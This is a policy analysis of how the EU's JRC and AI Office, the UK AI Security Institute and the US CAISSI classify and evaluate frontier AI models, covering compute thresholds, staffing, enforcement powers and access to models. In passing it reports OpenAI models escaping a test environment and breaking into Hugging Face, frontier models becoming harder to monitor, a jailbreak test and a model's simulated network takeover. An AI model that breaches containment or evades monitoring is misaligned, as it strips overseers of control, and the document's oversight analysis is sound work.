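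The guidelines include both formulas for estimating compute, but this is weak evidence of the pool's influence because the formulas were already standard. For the parameter formula, the Commission cites *Scaling laws for neural language models*, a 2020 paper. The rule on timing is also close to the experts' advice. Providers should estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. The guidelines leave out the fuller notices that the experts recommended at later stages.

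The Commission did not require two estimates, and a provider may use any method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, the model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, so its provider could in good faith report a figure below the 10^25 threshold when the true figure was above it.

The Commission was stricter than the experts on synthetic data. It counts the computation used to generate the data, including data the provider later discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. Suppose a second model with 100 billion parameters generated six trillion of the first model's training tokens, and the provider kept them private. At two operations per parameter for each token, this adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. Under the experts' proposal, reusable text like this would have added nothing.

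The threshold stayed at 10^25 because guidelines cannot change it. Changing it requires a delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts under powers the Act gives it. The Commission also did not adopt a capability score. A provider that wants to rebut the presumption may submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time. It will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that need managing.

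The Commission also used compute to decide which models are general-purpose. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft figure was 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission raised it after deciding that it was based partly on unrepresentative small models that academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

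The experts had looked for a criterion closer to the legal definition, which depends on the range of tasks a model can perform. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a conference paper with nearly the same title as one of the six studies, proposes testing models in four cognitive domains, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, and combining the results into a measure of generality. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the necessary capabilities and wanted a criterion that small companies could easily check. It still allows exceptions based on capability, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The Commission may also take benchmarks into account in future.

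Companies often modify another developer's model, which raises the question of when they become legally responsible for the result. The pool's study on this, as its title indicates, would decide by changes in the model's behaviour. The Commission again chose compute, and generally treats a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level. Erben and colleagues describe a training step that teaches a model to prefer useful answers. It took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on a model whose original training had taken 4 × 10^25, which is far below the one-third threshold. The step improved overall performance modestly, but they warn that such low-compute techniques can significantly enhance particular capabilities.

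The two remaining studies concern risks for which compute is a poor measure. One examines whether safety benchmarks can help to evaluate systemic risk. The other, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, is about reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, a biased or misleading model can harm society simply because many people use it, even if it is not especially advanced. Under the proposal, providers would report their user numbers every month, and a model that reached millions of people could face additional oversight. The guidelines set no such threshold and leave reach for the Commission to consider when it designates individual models.

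Overall, the Commission preferred rules that a company can apply with a simple calculation. This is defensible for a law that thousands of developers must apply to themselves, but it makes classification depend on training compute, and the JRC's own experts had described the link between compute and capability as weakening.

### The JRC's research on evaluation

JRC scientists have also studied evaluation themselves. The JRC's *Transparency & oversight* page lists a literature review that identifies nine challenges in AI benchmarking. The pool's compute study illustrates why benchmarks need such scrutiny. Scores can change with the wording of a prompt, and most tests cover narrow domains rather than real work. A model may fail a task because the tester worded the prompt poorly, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability. The version that a company submits for testing may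 also differ from the one it sells.

Together with the AI Office, the JRC also published a paper in *Science*, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Under the EU law principle of proportionality, a public measure may not go further than its aim requires. In model testing, this limits how much work a regulator can demand for a given risk. The early stopping points that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose are one way to respect this limit, since only the strongest models would undergo the most expensive tests.

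All this work is about how to test models, and none of it shows that the JRC has tested a frontier model itself. In November 2025 the JRC described its current work in this area as research on benchmarking methods and on categorising general-purpose models. The Commission has a separate evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

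## How the JRC compares with national AI safety institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a single AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The EU divides the same work among the AI Office, the JRC, contractors, outside evaluators and a panel of scientists. The JRC therefore has no exact counterpart abroad, and a comparison with the national institutes has to cover the whole EU arrangement.

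### The EU's division of labour

The nearest EU equivalent to a national institute is the AI Office's safety unit, one of six units listed in data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. In July 2026, Stan counted 36 people in the unit, which evaluates the most capable models on the market. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the unit at over 40 people and the whole office at more than 140 in a parliamentary reply. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

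The AI Office started small and has grown quickly. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff about six months before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and only about 30 of them were implementing the AI Act. Some of the later posts were for work other than testing models. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53 people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision.

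The Commission also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety. Five of the six lots each covered one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software to test models that act as agents.

The scientific panel covers nearly the same list. Its members, appointed in June 2026, serve in a personal capacity, advise on enforcement and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. At their first in-person meeting, on 23 November, they began to define their work on evaluations and the same kinds of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Unlike the JRC, which is part of the Commission, the panel is independent of it, but its members have other jobs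 and no laboratory.

Outside evaluators, by contrast, test a model as part of its provider's own duty to assess risk. A provider could be tempted to choose a lenient evaluator, so the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls for evaluators who know the subject, can run the tests, and are free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

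The JRC's documented role is research on methods, including the six studies on classifying models. The safety unit or a contractor is more likely than a JRC scientist to discover that a model gives dangerous answers about nerve agents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses to give the Office documents or access to a model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

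The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to model providers, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

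In the autumn, the Commission sent a second set of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

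All these requests rely on the company to describe its own conduct. The AI Office is considering a more intrusive method, and on 27 November it called for experts to join a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, including to internal models, documents and staff, over an extended period. The office has the power to demand access but is still working out what access would be useful. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should also get training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods, and when a provider may redact the findings or delay publication.

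### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Like the JRC, it is part of the government it advises. Britain has no general AI law obliging companies to submit their models, so the institute tests them by agreement.

The UK's AI Safety Institute started with more money than the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives £100 million for the institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office, citing the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Voss put the institute's staff at over 150 and concluded that the UK alone had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. There was a real gap, but his ratio overstates it because it compares everyone at the institute with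 only the 30 or so AI Office staff who were implementing the AI Act, and leaves out the JRC and any contractors.

The institute also recruited from the companies it would be testing. Within three months of its founding, it had hired people with over 50 years' combined technical experience at frontier labs, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. After more than 100 days, the AI Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. Pay probably contributed. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. The EU's Staff Regulations tie salaries at both the AI Office and the JRC to fixed grades. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute that year.

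An evaluation from April 2026 illustrates what the institute can do with such people. It tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, partly on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps in sequence, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. But the network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded target.

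The same model prompted a parliamentary question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Virkkunen gave her staff figures in reply.

The institute is close to the centre of government. In September 2026 Jade Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later its directors warned that AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising it, although they called this highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read passages to a committee of MPs the next day and had the letter published. According to a transcript posted by Byrne (*Today’s AI debate with Andy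 Burnham*, 2026), Burnham also backed independent verification, possibly by experts embedded in the labs.

### The US centre inside NIST

The American institute is more like the JRC, because it is part of a much older scientific organisation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the US measurement agency and has laboratories in fields from chemistry to cybersecurity. The Euratom Treaty gave the JRC a similar duty to standardise nuclear measurements. Both NIST and the JRC supply technical knowledge to people who make rules, and neither can fine a company.

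The centre is much less settled than its parent. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). It has lacked a firm legal basis. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

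The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The EU's single tender for contractors was also worth about $10 million. The US centre's staff are federal employees, whose pay is capped far below what AI companies offer, and some have left.

The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters'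 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

The centre has nevertheless done substantial testing. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones, using 19 benchmarks. One test combined openly malicious requests with a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. The centre did not need the company's cooperation, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The government had asked for assessments of Chinese models in its AI Action Plan, and the result suited its trade policy. As in the JRC's diesel work, the client chose what to test, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

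The centre depends on American companies' voluntary cooperation for its work on their unreleased models. It has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, but in September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress were asking why. It still publishes some work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened for comment on 24 November, is draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, for example to plan an attack. It does not report on any particular model.

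### The four bodies side by side

| | JRC | AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Commission department with origins in the Euratom Treaty | Part of the Commission's digital department, with powers under the AI Act | Part of the science department | Unit of NIST; House committee advanced a bill to put it into law in June 2026 |
| Staff | About 2,700, across all subjects | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the safety unit | Over 150 by Voss's earlier count | Small, with recent departures |
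| Money | About €600 million a year, across all subjects | €46.5 million at the start | £100 million at the start; now about $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Access to models | Through the Commission | Legal power to request it since August 2026 | By agreement with companies | By agreement, or by downloading open models |
| Published work on AI | Studies of methods and standards | Guidelines and workshop reports | Evaluations of named models; trend reports | Evaluations until a halt in 2026; draft guidance since |

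The JRC's figures are the largest in the table but the least informative, because most of its staff work on other subjects. For testing frontier models, the relevant number to compare with the British institute's staff is the 40 or so people in the safety unit, plus whoever the contractors employ.

### Permanence and political favour

The JRC survived the failure of its original reactor programme, so it is unlikely to disappear because a new commissioner dislikes its findings. The American centre has changed its name twice and lost two directors in four months, and its reporting line has shifted towards the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials there could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. JRC scientists have less reason to worry about this, even though the JRC also works for a political body.

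But a permanent body can also go on without a clear purpose, as the JRC did for years. The British institute's survival also suggests that a young body can outlast its founders. Burnham, who leads a different party from Sunak, credited him with creating the institute and called it a "global asset".

Closeness to political leaders can help or hurt an institute. Some people think that moving the American centre nearer to the president would bring it more prominence and money. In London, closeness gave the institute's warning a national audience within a day. But Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". A similar letter to him might well have been ignored. A voluntary system is vulnerable to such attitudes because they affect both the institute's budget and companies' willingness to cooperate. If political interest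 faded in the EU, the AI Act would still oblige companies to answer the Commission's questions, although officials would still have to send them.

### Access by law and access by consent

The EU arrangement's main advantage is that its scientists work beside a regulator that can compel access. The British institute could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic let it. When access is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse, delay or attach conditions. Liam Byrne, a British MP, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

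Defenders of the national institutes can answer that a legal demand produces only what the regulator knew to ask for. A good evaluation also needs the company's engineers to explain what they built and which tests they would worry about, and people tend to volunteer more to a trusted partner than to an authority that may fine them. The AI Office's interest in embedded evaluators suggests that it also sees the limits of written requests. But a regulator can start with cooperation and use its legal power if that fails, while an institute without that power cannot compel a company that refuses.

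The JRC can also draw on an unusual range of expertise. Many staff at its Karlsruhe laboratory have handled plutonium and could judge whether a model's advice on nuclear material would work. Few AI companies employ anyone with that experience. The JRC also has specialists in health, energy and cybersecurity. NIST has comparable breadth, and the British institute can ask other parts of its government for help. The JRC's advantage will remain largely theoretical until it assigns these specialists to test models. So far, its published work on general-purpose AI has come from researchers who study algorithms and from the outside experts they recruited.

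### Speed, testing and advice

The evidence that the EU is slow comes mostly from the AI Office, which is separate from the JRC but has the same staff rules. The JRC was also late in publishing the expert pool's studies, which it released three months after the guidelines they were meant to inform. That is a serious delay when a leading model can be out of date within months. The JRC did publish the studies, though, including recommendations that the Commission had rejected. The American centre was faster but later stopped publishing its evaluations.

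The lack of documented frontier testing is harder to excuse. One defence is that the JRC's task is to develop methods, while the safety unit and the contractors apply them. This division makes sense if the people who design the tests quickly learn how the tests fail. The British institute gets this feedback almost automatically because it employs both the designers and the testers. JRC engineers also got it at Ispra when they tested cars themselves.

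The regulator may ignore the JRC's advice, and the Commission did set aside several of the expert pool's proposals on training compute. The national institutes have the same limitation. The British institute cannot bind the prime minister, and CAISSI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Governments are unlikely to let their scientists make binding decisions about which products may be sold, and it isn't clear that they should. But the British institute's advice is more visible than the JRC's. De Zoete and Burnikell signed their warning as directors of the institute, and the government published it, so voters can now ask what Burnham did about it. The JRC's editors distanced themselves from the expert studies, which makes it easier for the Commission to ignore the studies quietly.

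### Two letters asking for more capacity

By September 2026, eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission in an open letter to raise its enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report on the letter, predicts that until then the AI Office will act selectively and mainly on complaints. The report exaggerates when it describes the 36 as regulators of the EU's whole AI industry, because national authorities are responsible for most high-risk systems. The request is modest, since it would give the EU about as many people in 2030 as Voss had already counted at the British institute, and Voss wanted at least 200 in the AI Office's safety and compliance units.

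In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent the European Council a second open letter, about what those people should be able to do. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported it. As Uuk summarises it, the organisations want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on compute use and evaluation results.

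Checking a compute figure and checking an evaluation result call for different skills. Checking a compute figure means comparing a declared quantity with physical evidence, such as chips and electricity bills. JRC scientists have long done something similar for nuclear inspectors, who compare the material a plant declares with what they can measure. Checking an evaluation result means having people who know how to get the model's best performance run the test again on the same version. The AI Office has the legal power to obtain the model, but it depends on a unit of about 40 people and its contractors to do the testing.
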